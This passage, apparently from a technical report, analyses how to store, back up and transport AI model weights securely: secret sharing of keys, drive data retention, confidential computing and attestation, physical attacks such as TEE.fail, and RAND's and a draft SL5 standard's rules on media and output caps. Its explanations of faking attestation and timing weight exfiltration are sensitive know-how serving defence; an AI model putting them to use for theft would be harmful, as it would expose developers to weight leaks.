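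Raising the limit also becomes much harder to justify. If 100 guesses would find the chosen PIN in one case out of ten, the extra 90 guesses raise the yearly risk of a leak by one in 2,000. The chance that they save the owner from a lockout is still one in 1,000. The higher limit would then do more harm than good if a leak were more than twice as bad as a lockout.

A thief who can copy the encrypted data key will find any six-digit PIN by guessing offline. A successful theft is then as likely as the owner forgetting the PIN, at 1% a year each. Lowering the attempt limit doesn't stop this thief, but it still makes the owner more likely to be locked out.

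The result also depends on the drive holding the last copy of the weights. If the owner can restore them from another copy, a lockout costs perhaps $1,000, including a new drive and a few hours of work. With a random six-digit PIN and the same 1% chances, the risk of a leak would then outweigh the risk of a lockout if the leak did more than $100 million of damage. For such an owner, erasing the drive after ten failed attempts is sensible, and erasing it after three might be too.

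## How can copies and keys be arranged so that one loss is not fatal?

An owner can keep several copies of the encrypted weights at little risk, but anyone who finds a full copy of the key can read them all. The safest arrangement is usually to keep drives in several places and split the key into shares, so that the owner can still recover the key after losing one share but a thief can't recover it from a single share.

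### Why the drive and the key should travel apart

A second encrypted drive protects the owner if the first one breaks, disappears or erases itself. A thief who takes it gets only scrambled data, as long as the password is too strong to guess offline. A second copy of the key, such as a written password or a recovery code, protects an owner who forgets the password or loses another note of it, but anyone who finds that copy can open every drive that uses the key.

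Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of getting the drive and a 2% chance of getting the key. If the drive and key are in different buildings and the thefts are independent, the chance of the thief getting both is 0.04%. If they are in the same bag, the chance is 2%, which is 50 times as high.

For a delivery, the owner should send the drive first. After the recipient checks the seal, the serial number and the hash of the encrypted file, the owner sends the key by a different route. If the drive never arrives, the owner destroys that key and sends another drive encrypted with a new key. Sending the key first is riskier because someone who secretly copied it could then wait for the drive.

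### How secret sharing works

Shamir (1979) pointed out in *How to Share a Secret* that keeping a key in one well-guarded place is the most secure arrangement but very unreliable, because a single computer breakdown, sudden death or act of sabotage can make the key inaccessible. Keeping several copies is more reliable but gives intruders and disloyal staff more chances to get one.

Cutting the key in half doesn't protect against loss, because losing either half is still fatal. Each half also reveals part of the key, so a thief with half of an 80-bit password has only 40 bits left to guess, which is feasible offline.

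Shamir's method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. To split a secret into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, the software draws a line whose value at x = 0 is the secret and gives each custodian a different point elsewhere on the line.

Take 42 as the secret. The software picks a prime number larger than the secret, say 101, and does all its arithmetic on a "clock" with 101 hours, so that 101 becomes 0 and 102 becomes 1. It then picks a random slope, say 75:

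q(x) = 42 + 75x (mod 101)

| Share | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 75 = 117, minus 101 | 16 |
| 2 | 42 + 150 = 192, minus 101 | 91 |
| 3 | 42 + 225 = 267, minus 202 | 65 |

The holders of shares 1 and 2 can see that the value rises by 75 from one point to the next. They go back one step from share 1 and get 16 − 75 = −59, which is 42 on the clock. Any other pair of shares gives the same answer.

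Someone who has only share 1 learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 16, and if it were 1, the slope would be 15. Every number from 0 to 100 fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. This requires clock arithmetic, because with ordinary arithmetic and a positive slope, share 1 would be 117, which would reveal that the secret was below 117.

A real 256-bit key needs a much larger prime, or the software can split the key into short blocks and share each one separately. Each share is about as long as the key, so it fits on a sheet of paper as 64 letters and digits. To require three shares, the software uses a parabola, which three points determine. Higher thresholds need more complex curves. Padlocks would be impractical for the same task. In a puzzle Shamir cites, any six of eleven scientists must be able to open a cabinet, which requires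 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

The method has two practical weaknesses. First, the whole key is on one computer while the software splits it and again while the custodians rebuild it, so malware on that computer could steal it. Second, a miscopied share produces a wrong key. The encryption software would reject that key, but two custodians would need the third custodian's share to tell which of theirs was wrong.

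### Comparing the arrangements

Suppose that over ten years the owner has a 5% chance of losing each copy or share, that a thief has a 2% chance of getting each one, and that all these events are independent. With two-of-three sharing, the owner loses the key only if at least two shares disappear. If p is the chance of losing one share, the chance of this is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 5%, this is about 0.7%. The same formula with p = 2% gives the thief's chance of getting the key.

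| Arrangement | Owner loses the key | Thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 2% |
| Two full copies | 0.25% | About 4% |
| Three shares, all needed | 14% | 0.0008% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.008% |

A second full copy of the key makes loss 20 times less likely but almost doubles the risk of theft. Two-of-three sharing reduces both risks compared with a single copy. Requiring all three shares protects extremely well against theft, but makes the owner nearly three times as likely to lose the key as with a single copy.

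In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of cryptography experts, had to void an online election. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* explains that counting the votes required secret keys from all three trustees, and one had lost his. The rule was meant to stop two trustees from secretly decrypting votes together. heise online's *WTF* observed that the IACR had apparently considered such collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the IACR decided to require only two of the three keys in future and to give trustees clearer written instructions. The IACR could hold its election again, but the last copy of a model is irreplaceable.

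The same calculation for three encrypted drives, each with a 5% chance of being lost, gives a 0.0125% chance of losing all three. The owner is almost 60 times as likely to lose the key under two-of-three sharing as to lose every drive, so a fourth drive would add very little protection.

### One fire or one dishonest custodian

The table understates the risk if one event can affect several shares. Suppose two of the three shares are in the same building, and a fire has an additional 1% chance of destroying it. The risk of losing the key rises from 0.7% to 1.7%, and most of that risk comes from the fire.

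The risk of theft also rises when one person can access more than one share. If a custodian with a 2% chance of being dishonest also looks after a colleague's share, the risk of theft is at least 2%, about 17 times the figure in the table. An IT administrator who can read all three custodians' files is just as dangerous, even without an official share.

Custodians may also recruit each other. If a dishonest custodian has a 10% chance of persuading one of the others to help, the risk of theft rises from 0.12% to about 0.7%. Custodians should therefore work in different teams and places and have different managers. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes NIST's advice that, where two people must authorise a sensitive action together, organisations consider rotating that duty, which makes it harder for two people to collude over a long period.

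Three identical drives from one batch can fail together because they may share a faulty chip or firmware bug. The SL5 draft requires network encryption devices from two different suppliers to guard against shared flaws. Buying backup drives from different makers would reduce the same risk.

### How long an unplugged drive keeps its data

Flash memory slowly loses the electric charge that represents the data, so a drive can fail while sitting untouched in a safe. JEDEC, which sets standards for memory chips, has a test for this, which Intel (2012) explained in a guide to its solid-state drives. The manufacturer first wears the drive out by writing as much data as it is rated for. A consumer drive must then hold its data without power for a year at 30 °C, and a data-centre drive for three months at 40 °C. The standard allows up to 3% of drives to fail (Cox, 2011, *JEDEC SSD Endurance Workloads*).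 *Endurance of NVMe, SAS, and SATA SSDs* (Hands, 2021) includes a table with the same storage periods from a later edition of the standard.

It would be a mistake to conclude that any unplugged drive goes blank after a year. JEDEC's chairman attributed a burst of attention to the standard to "an erroneous understanding of the retention data". The test is for a worn-out drive, while a drive that holds frozen weights may be written only once. Intel's estimates for its 320 Series at 30 °C show how much this matters:

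| Wear, as a share of the drive's limit | Time it holds data without power |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 year |
| 36.5% | About 3.5 years |
| 7.5% | 8 to 9 years |
| Less than 1% | More than 25 years |

These estimates are for an old drive that stored two bits in each cell. Current drives often store three or four, which leaves less room for error. A more recent guide, Innodisk's *iRetention 2.0* (2025), specifies data retention of ten years for the company's new industrial drives and one year at the end of their life, both at 40 °C. JEDEC's test does not cover USB sticks or memory cards, and buyers often can't find out what type of flash these contain.

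Heat shortens these times. According to Intel's formula, the charge loss that limits worn drives is almost four times as fast at 40 °C as at 30 °C. Lightly used drives lose charge mostly through a different kind of leakage that hardly depends on temperature, so an archive needs a cool room, but refrigeration would help little.

When a drive is in regular use, its controller renews the data by moving it between cells, but this stops when the power is off. Plugging the drive in for a few minutes may not renew much. Rewriting the whole encrypted file, preferably to a new drive, is safer, and every three years would be a cautious interval for flash.

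Hard disks store data magnetically, so they do not have this leakage, but their motors and other moving parts can fail after years on a shelf. Replacing the disks about every five years is a reasonable plan. Makers of magnetic tape commonly rate it for up to 30 years in cool, dry storage. Finding a machine to read an old tape may be the harder problem, because a new tape drive usually reads only its own generation of tapes and at most one or two earlier ones. An archive could combine a disk and a tape, since they are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

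### Keeping damage small

A small region of a drive becomes unreadable more often than the whole drive fails. JEDEC's limit for consumer drives is one uncorrectable error in 10¹⁵ bits read. A 1 TB file contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so a drive at that limit would have about a 0.8% chance of an error each time someone read the whole file.

The encryption mode determines how much data the owner loses to one wrong bit. With XTS, the error scrambles only 16 bytes, while with GCM the software rejects the whole chunk that contains it. At two bytes per weight, a 1 MiB chunk holds about half a million weights. The model might still run with those weights set to zero, but it would no longer be the same model.

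A separate hash for each part lets the owner find which parts are damaged. For 140 GB in 1 MiB parts, the list of hashes takes about 4 MB. Suppose two copies of the file each have ten damaged parts in random places. A single hash of the whole file would show only that both copies were bad. With the list, the owner can combine the good parts from each copy, and the chance that the same part is damaged in both is less than 1 in 1,000. If the copies are encrypted with different data keys, the owner has to decrypt the good parts before combining them.

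Error-correcting data can repair damage without a second copy. The common Reed–Solomon method uses the same mathematics as secret sharing, but for reliability instead of secrecy. The software treats each group of 100 parts of the file as points on a curve and calculates ten more points. It can rebuild the group from any 100 of the 110. The extra parts take up 10% more space, or 14 GB for a 140 GB file. Damage often affects neighbouring parts, so each group should be spread across the whole file. The software can calculate the extra parts from the encrypted file, so the person maintaining the archive doesn't need the key. The extra parts won't help if the whole drive is lost, so the owner still needs a second drive.

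Damage is most dangerous in the header, a small area where encryption software keeps the salt, its settings and the encrypted data key. On Linux, a LUKS2 header normally takes up 16 MiB. If the part containing the encrypted data key becomes unreadable, the correct password can no longer open the drive, even if all the weights are intact. The owner should back up the header when setting up the drive and store the backup somewhere else.

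A header backup also creates a security risk. Like any earlier copy of the drive, it still opens with the old password after the password is changed, and it can undo a cryptographic erasure. After changing the password, the owner should make a new backup and destroy the old one. Drives with built-in encryption generally don't let the owner export the header, so the owner needs a second drive instead.

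### A workable routine

A company could keep one encrypted drive at each of three sites, with a different custodian near each site holding one share of the key. A burglar who took a drive and the nearest share could not read the weights, and the company could recover from the loss of an entire site. These tasks would keep the arrangement working:

| When | Task | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Create and split the key, and test all three pairs of shares | Two people, on a computer with no network connection |
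| Every year | Check the hashes on each drive and the seal on each share | One person at each site, without the key |
| Every two years | Restore the weights completely from one drive | Two custodians |
| Every three to five years | Copy the encrypted file to new drives | Two people, without the key |
| When a custodian leaves | Issue new shares and destroy the old ones | Two custodians and the replacement |
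| When the key may have leaked | Encrypt the weights again with a new data key | Two custodians |

Two people should be present whenever the whole key exists, so that neither can copy it unobserved. They print each share, seal it in a numbered, opaque envelope, and wipe the computer afterwards.

If the custodians check the shares every year and replace any missing one at once, the ten-year risk of losing the key falls from 0.7% to about 0.08%. The higher figure applies if nobody notices a missing share for ten years. With yearly checks, the key is lost only if two shares disappear in the same year.

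To replace the shares, the software draws a new line through the same secret. Shamir notes that an old share can't be combined with a new one, so a thief would have to get two from the same set. Replacing the shares also makes a departing custodian's share useless, provided the others destroy their old shares. Replacing all the shares every year would cut the ten-year risk of theft from 0.12% to about 0.01%, though each replacement briefly exposes the whole key.

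For a test restore, the custodians decrypt the file, compare its hash with that of the original weights, and run the model on a few fixed questions. A matching hash shows that the weights are unchanged, and running the model shows that the company still has working software for them. Different pairs of custodians should take part each time, because an untested share might be illegible.

The inventory should list each drive's serial number, location, date of writing and hashes, and who holds each key share, but not the key itself. The inventory would be very useful to a thief, so it needs protection too. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy of the weights, and that at most 20 people be able to make one. These approvals help keep the inventory complete.

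A new data key protects only the drives that the company encrypts again, not copies that a thief already has. The company should test the new drives before it destroys the old ones, or a mistake in the re-encryption could leave it without the weights.

### Is every extra copy another target?

RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can let someone steal the weights even if security is otherwise comprehensive. For its highest security level, SL5, it proposes banning any alternative way to recover a key, so the recovery shares would be a weakness by that standard.

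Each extra full copy of the key increases the risk that someone steals the weights, and so does each extra drive with a guessable password. An extra drive with strong encryption adds much less risk because a thief would still need the key, although the thief could keep the data in case someone later breaks the encryption.

Whether adding custodians raises the risk of theft depends on the threshold. If the owner goes from three shares to five but still requires only two, the risk roughly triples, from 0.12% to 0.38%. If the owner also raises the threshold to three, the risk falls to 0.008%. These figures don't account for the fact that each custodian is another person who knows about the archive and whom an attacker could bribe or threaten. The owner should keep custodians' names confidential and appoint no more than the archive needs.

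A ban on key recovery makes sense for a drive that carries a spare copy to a customer. If the key is lost, the owner can send another drive, so recovery shares would add risk for almost no benefit. But if the drive holds the last copy of a retired model, the same ban means one forgotten password could make the model permanently unreadable.

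## What remains protected once the drive is unlocked?

Encryption protects the weights only while the drive is locked. Once the owner unlocks it, malware on the computer can copy the file as easily as the owner can. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted until they reach an isolated part of the machine, but researchers with physical access have defeated some of these systems.

### From the drive to the accelerator

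To run a large model, a computer copies the weights from the drive into its main memory, and from there to an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that does the model's calculations. It has to decrypt the weights somewhere along this path. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, judges them too immature for AI models.

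A drive with built-in encryption decrypts the weights before sending them to the computer, so they cross the cable unencrypted. With software encryption, the weights stay encrypted until the computer's processor decrypts them. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts them only inside an enclave, an isolated area whose memory other software can't read. The table shows where an attacker could read the weights in each case.

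| Place | Drive's own encryption | Software encryption | Software encryption with an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked drive | No | No | No |
| Cable from the unlocked drive | Yes | No | No |
| Main memory | Yes | Yes | Not through other software |
| Connection to the accelerator | Yes | Yes | No, if the accelerator supports confidential computing |
| Accelerator memory | Yes | Yes | Not through other software, but possibly with physical access |

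Unplugging the drive does not remove the copies of the weights in memory. The computer may also have written some of the decrypted weights to its own disk, for example if it ran short of memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights stay in the accelerator while the model runs, usually in large continuous blocks that the software reads in a predictable order. A company that runs the model every day therefore exposes the weights for months, but an owner can check the hash of an encrypted backup without exposing them.

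### How a compromised computer gets the weights

A drive cannot distinguish the owner's software from malware, because requests from both arrive through the same cable. If the owner can open the file, malware with the same permissions can copy it. On a computer without a network connection, the malware still has to get the copy out, perhaps on the next USB device someone plugs in. Until then, it has to hide up to a terabyte of data, which gives the owner some chance of noticing.

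A keylogger, a program or small device that records typing, captures the password. The attacker can then use the password to unlock an encrypted copy made earlier, or a drive stolen later.

An attacker can also tamper with the computer while the drive is locked away. They can alter the computer's startup software or fit a recording device, then wait for the owner to unlock the drive. For an archive, this might be during the test restore that a careful owner does every two years. The computer therefore also needs protection between uses. The safest choice is a computer that the owner uses for nothing else, never connects to a network, and keeps under seal.

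### What keypads, signed firmware and read-only mode prevent

| Feature of the drive | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keypad | A keylogger on the computer cannot record the PIN | Malware can copy the files after unlocking, and a hidden camera can record the PIN |
| Signed firmware | Malware cannot replace the drive's internal software | The genuine firmware may have flaws |
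| Read-only mode | Malware cannot change or delete the weights, or write anything else to the drive | Malware can still copy the weights |

If a USB stick accepts unsigned firmware, malware might reprogram it to act as a keyboard and type commands into the next computer it is plugged into. A valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved the firmware, but it may have approved a bad design, as happened with several drives in Meijer and van Gastel's study.

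Read-only mode also blocks one way of getting data out of an isolated computer, because malware cannot hide stolen files on a drive that does not accept writes. The drive itself has to enforce the mode, since malware can change an operating system setting.

None of these features stops an infected computer from reading the weights. Encrypting the file separately in software does, if the owner decrypts it on a different computer. The owner can unlock the drive on an ordinary office computer, copy the file while it is still encrypted, and decrypt it only on the machine that will run the model. Malware on the office computer then can't read the weights, though malware on the second machine still could.

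### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights even if attackers control the machine's operating system. The processor blocks all other software from the enclave's memory and turns off the debugging tools that could reveal its contents.

The owner also needs evidence that the enclave is genuine and running the right program. The hardware provides this through attestation, in which it calculates hashes of the software, called measurements, and signs them with a key that only the hardware should have. If anyone changes the program, the measurements change.

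Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a key server can use attestation to decide who gets the data key. They had cloud storage in mind, but the same steps work for a drive:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a wrapping key, and puts both encrypted items on the drive. The wrapping key stays on the owner's key server.
2. The recipient copies the encrypted weights to the machine and starts the approved program in an enclave.
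3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the key server the encrypted data key and a signed attestation that includes the temporary public key.
4. The server checks the signature and the measurements. If they are acceptable, it decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key.
5. The enclave recovers the data key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights.

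A drive shipped this way carries no usable key. It has no password for a thief to guess or a border official to demand from the courier. The drawback is that if the owner loses the wrapping key, every drive that depends on it becomes unreadable.

The protection must also cover the accelerator. Nvidia's H100 GPU supports confidential computing, so it can receive the weights in encrypted form. An owner can connect an enclave to an accelerator that lacks this support, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement is not fully secure.

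### Weak points in the key server and the approved program

The key server now needs as much protection as the weights. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient option, but an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the access rules and decrypt everything. An owner who runs the server on their own machine avoids this risk, but has to build it securely and make sure it checks attestations correctly.

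A third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively make this mandatory. But this option is risky for the last copy of a model, because some enclaves have no permanent storage and a power cut could destroy the key.

For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when someone needs to decrypt the weights. This suits delivery by drive, which may need the server only once, although the enclave must request the key again after a restart.

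Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. An approved program that can export the weights will still pass every check. The owner therefore has to audit the source code and confirm that the program was built from it. One way to confirm this is to have several parties build the program independently and compare the results. If someone later finds a flaw, the owner must withdraw approval from the old version, because attackers could otherwise run it to obtain the key.

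### Running encrypted models without a connection

An isolated site may be unable to contact the owner's key server. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative for edge devices, which are computers that run a model where people use it, such as in a robot or camera. Before delivery, the model's supplier permanently writes a secret key into fuses in the device's processor, where only the enclave can read it. The supplier can then send the encrypted model on a storage device. The enclave checks the signature, derives the decryption key from the secret in the fuses and runs the model, all without a network.

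The researchers built this on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and similar machines. To avoid rewriting each model for the enclave, they converted it to WebAssembly, a format that runs on many kinds of processor. They then timed an image-recognition model over 500 runs in each of three settings:

| Where the model ran | Average time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|
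| Ordinary software on Linux | 1.00 |
| WebAssembly on Linux | 1.92 |
| WebAssembly in the enclave | 2.03 |

The model would take twice as long to run for an owner who switched from ordinary software to the WebAssembly version inside the enclave. Most of that slowdown seems to come from WebAssembly. The researchers emphasise that the enclave made the WebAssembly version only 5.6% slower, which is a fair measure of the enclave's own effect. In a separate set of standard calculations, an ordinary program ran 2.6% slower inside the enclave.

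These results provide little evidence about large language models. The test model was 13.6 MiB, and a 140 GB weights file is almost 10,000 times as large. The enclave could not use the GPU or run parts of a calculation in parallel. The ordinary version of the image model was already too big to load into the enclave, so the table has no row for that combination. The timings also leave out decryption, which took longer for larger files.

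*Tessera* (2026) addresses the speed problem with a design that sends encrypted weights to an edge device's accelerator at close to the connection's full speed. It is a reference design, and a manufacturer would still have to build the necessary identity keys into its chips. It also does not yet authenticate the weights, so an attacker might alter a few bits without anyone noticing.

The drawback of working offline is that the supplier cannot withdraw a key stored permanently in the device. If the device breaks, a drive encrypted only for that device can no longer be decrypted. This makes the method suitable for delivering a spare copy, but not for an archive.

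### The Weight Custody Manifest

Companies that want to release keys after attestation currently have to build much of the system themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, reports that the industry has no common standard for checking attestations from different makers' hardware. Some commercial products exist, including one for which Corvex (2026), an American AI infrastructure company, announced early availability in March.

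In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open specification called the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a small file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key server, sign it. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explained the process in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key server sends the machine a single-use challenge, so an attacker can't reuse an old attestation. It then encrypts the data key for the enclave that answered, so a machine that passes on another machine's attestation can't read the key.

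The manifest also requires the enclave to renew its permission at set intervals, or else stop running the model and wipe the key. This lets a builder end a customer's access, as long as the enclave works properly. The builder can't recall weights that someone has already extracted, and this scheme doesn't suit a site without regular contact with the key server.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The public demonstration, however, runs on an ordinary computer with invented attestations and a placeholder key, and it loads no weights. When Siddique tried it, the server released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one.

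The public test suite's 91 checks use invented certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. They test whether the software follows the specification but don't show that the hardware keeps the weights secret. Siddique also notes that the software can't prove that a machine has wiped the key from its memory. The specification has not reached version 1.0, so it is best treated as a promising draft.

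Help Net Security notes that a valid signature can't show whether it came from a genuine enclave or from an attacker who has extracted the signing key from the hardware.

### What physical access can defeat

Researchers extracted such keys in 2025. Three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the first two worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked on the newer DDR5 and affected current confidential computing systems from Intel and AMD. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

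The processors encrypt the data they send to memory, but repeated data can produce recognisable patterns. TEE.fail shows how to use such patterns to recover the keys that sign attestations. With one of these keys, an attacker can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave, and the owner's server may then send it the data key. TEE.fail also demonstrates running GPU programs outside the protected environment while passing Nvidia's attestation.

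The manufacturers do not dispute the attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, adds that Intel can't fix the memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code. Vandenberghe and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their threat model.

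This position is reasonable for a guarded data centre whose operator the owner trusts. It is much less reassuring for a developer who ships weights to a customer it does not trust, because the customer has the machine and can open it. An attacker may not need that machine if the key server accepts any genuine machine of an approved type, because a signing key taken from a similar second-hand server could be enough. The owner can reduce this risk by accepting only machines that it has inspected, sealed and listed individually, and by controlling who can enter the room.

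The accelerator's memory may be another weak point. *CloakLM* says that someone who probes the hardware or bypasses its firmware can recover readable weights from that memory, even in confidential mode, and proposes scattering the weights around the memory in a secret order. Corvex says that Nvidia's recent GPUs encrypt their memory in this mode, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe data in an accelerator's private memory as unencrypted, which supports *CloakLM*'s claim. An owner should assume that the weights are readable there unless Nvidia's documentation for the exact model shows otherwise.

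### Hardware that never exports the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical solution, the secure weight module (SWM), which would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant device. It would accept a question and return an answer, but would have no command for reading out the weights. It would also have no operating system, because any extra software gives attackers another possible way in.

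In the proposed design, the owner writes the weights once to a dedicated memory. Fixed connections let the calculating circuits use the weights but keep the weights out of the area that holds questions and answers. A separate monitor checks that the chip performs only permitted operations. Security modules for cryptographic keys already work on a similar principle but are much simpler. An SWM has to fit the equivalent of a full GPU inside the protected case.

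Nobody appears to have built an SWM. Gekker and colleagues describe it as a proposal and expect that the complete device is several years from production. They cite estimates that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would alone take 18 months to four years. They suggest a target of less than 10% performance loss.

Even a perfect SWM would leak some information about the model through its answers. An attacker could ask a very large number of questions and train another model to imitate the replies, a technique called distillation. The device could limit the number of questions or the detail in each answer, but either limit would make the model less useful to legitimate customers.

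*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways to tie weights to hardware. One uses a physical unclonable function, as the foil enclosures described earlier do, so that the weights work properly only on one chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors, which leaves no separate file to copy. A well-equipped laboratory might still be able to read them from the chip, as Skorobogatov could see the program code in some secure elements.

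Hardware that never releases its weights can't be used to make a backup. If an SWM failed, its weights would be lost, so the owner would still need an encrypted copy made before loading them.

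## When do AI security standards allow weights on portable media?

Two detailed public proposals for protecting weights treat portable drives differently. RAND's 2024 benchmarks require weights to stay on servers and allow few copies. The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 requires encrypted physical media for large transfers out of its most protected computers. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the server rule mainly targets copies that employees make for convenience, while the draft covers planned transfers between guarded sites, but the two do differ at SL5.

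### Storage rules from SL1 to SL5

Each RAND level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the rules.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main rules on stored weights | Room for an encrypted drive holding the full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption, as far as practical | Yes |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Servers only, no laptops or other local devices, 256-bit encryption | None for employees' own copies. Backups are a grey area |
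| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central locations, and senior approval for each new copy | Perhaps, as an approved copy |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their operations | Isolated machines with a hardware cap on output and no usable USB ports | Very little |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that never releases the weights | None for an ordinary drive |

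At SL2, the weights must not become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", a description that fits a copy on a USB stick. The company must either block such copies or regularly search its network for them. Blocking is much safer because a network search can't find a copy on an unplugged drive.

SL3 leaves some room for portable drives, despite the words "servers only". RAND allows another full copy when a company needs one, for example to set up a new data centre, if the copy stays under the same access controls. SL3 also blocks only unapproved devices from USB ports, so an encrypted drive could carry an approved copy from one server to another.

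SL4 makes it much harder to put weights on portable media. Staff have to remove the USB ports from the machines that hold the weights or fill the ports with epoxy, and nobody may bring a USB stick near those machines.

At SL5, several people must review anything that leaves the isolated network on a drive, disc or sheet of paper. The device must be easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, that means 10 GB, so a DVD would qualify but a 16 GB USB stick would not. Total exports may not exceed 50 GB a month. Only a special hardware module that never releases the weights, like the SWM described earlier, may carry the full set out. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example of such a module. RAND also asked for its case to meet "Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a standard with only four levels.

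The number of defences required is another obstacle. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. Two separate layers of encryption might satisfy SL3, but it's hard to see how a drive carried in a briefcase could have the eight layers required at SL5.

These rules are strict partly because RAND considered only the theft of weights, not the risk that the owner might lose them or that someone might alter them. From that point of view, a backup is just another copy that could be stolen. In a separate list of controls, RAND addresses both theft and loss. It tells companies to store weights on secure servers instead of local devices and to back them up regularly in "secure locations", but doesn't specify what kind of storage to use.

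### Why the SL5 draft caps outgoing data

The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its design puts one protected area inside another. The outer area, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks but can link several buildings through encrypted cables. Inside it are Weight Enclaves, which contain the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. A Weight Enclave is a group of machines in a single building, much larger than the processor enclaves described earlier.

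People and programs in the outer area can send questions to a Weight Enclave and receive answers, but hardware limits how fast data can leave. Answers are much smaller than the model, so a low enough limit lets them through while making it impractically slow to steal the model. The main advantage of this limit is that it works even if nobody notices the attempt.

With a cap of 1 MB/s, sending out a 1 TB model would take 11.6 days, which is far too short a delay to rely on. An attacker also may not need the whole file. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 would halve its size, and the model would probably still work well. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

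| Cap on outgoing data | Full 1 TB | 500 GB, at 4 bits per weight | 100 GB, with a tenfold safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 28 hours |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 58 days | 11.6 days |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 1.6 years | 116 days |
| 1.6 kB/s | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's example for SL4, which limits a year's output to 5% of the size of the weights.

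A low cap also restricts legitimate users. If a token is about four bytes, 10 kB/s carries 2,500 tokens a second, shared among all the model's users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining results before sending them out. They acknowledge that a cap fails unless the necessary output is much smaller than the model. Their draft gives no figure for the cap and lists the right threshold as an open question.

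Organizations can easily set a cap too high by accident. For SL3, RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model. It also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could export 600 GB a year, 60 times the limit. A single dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take the whole model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or 10 months at 4 bits per weight.

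The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group if the cap is very low and covers every connection, but it doesn't show how much disruption a company would accept.

### A drive has no speed limit

The draft does not allow direct network connections between Weight Enclaves. Data can leave an enclave through its capped connection, but sending a 1 TB model at 10 kB/s would take years. A company that trains a model in one building and wants to run it in another therefore has to move the weights on encrypted physical media.

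A courier who takes ten hours to deliver a 1 TB drive moves data at an average of 28 MB/s, which is 28 times a cap of 1 MB/s and 2,800 times a cap of 10 kB/s. A larger drive delivered in the same time would raise the average further.

The bandwidth cap protects the weights without relying on anyone's judgment, because it slows transfers by honest staff and thieves alike. With a drive, protection depends on who may write to it, who holds the key, who carries it, and whether someone checks that it arrived. One mistake or dishonest approval can release the whole model in an afternoon.

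### What the draft requires for physical media

Thiergart and colleagues say very little about the media themselves beyond asking for encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards". The draft does not specify the type of drive, the encryption method, where to keep the key, how to seal the package, or how to erase the drive afterwards.

The draft requires FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt network traffic between buildings. It doesn't require Level 3 for portable drives, though a company could choose a drive that meets it.

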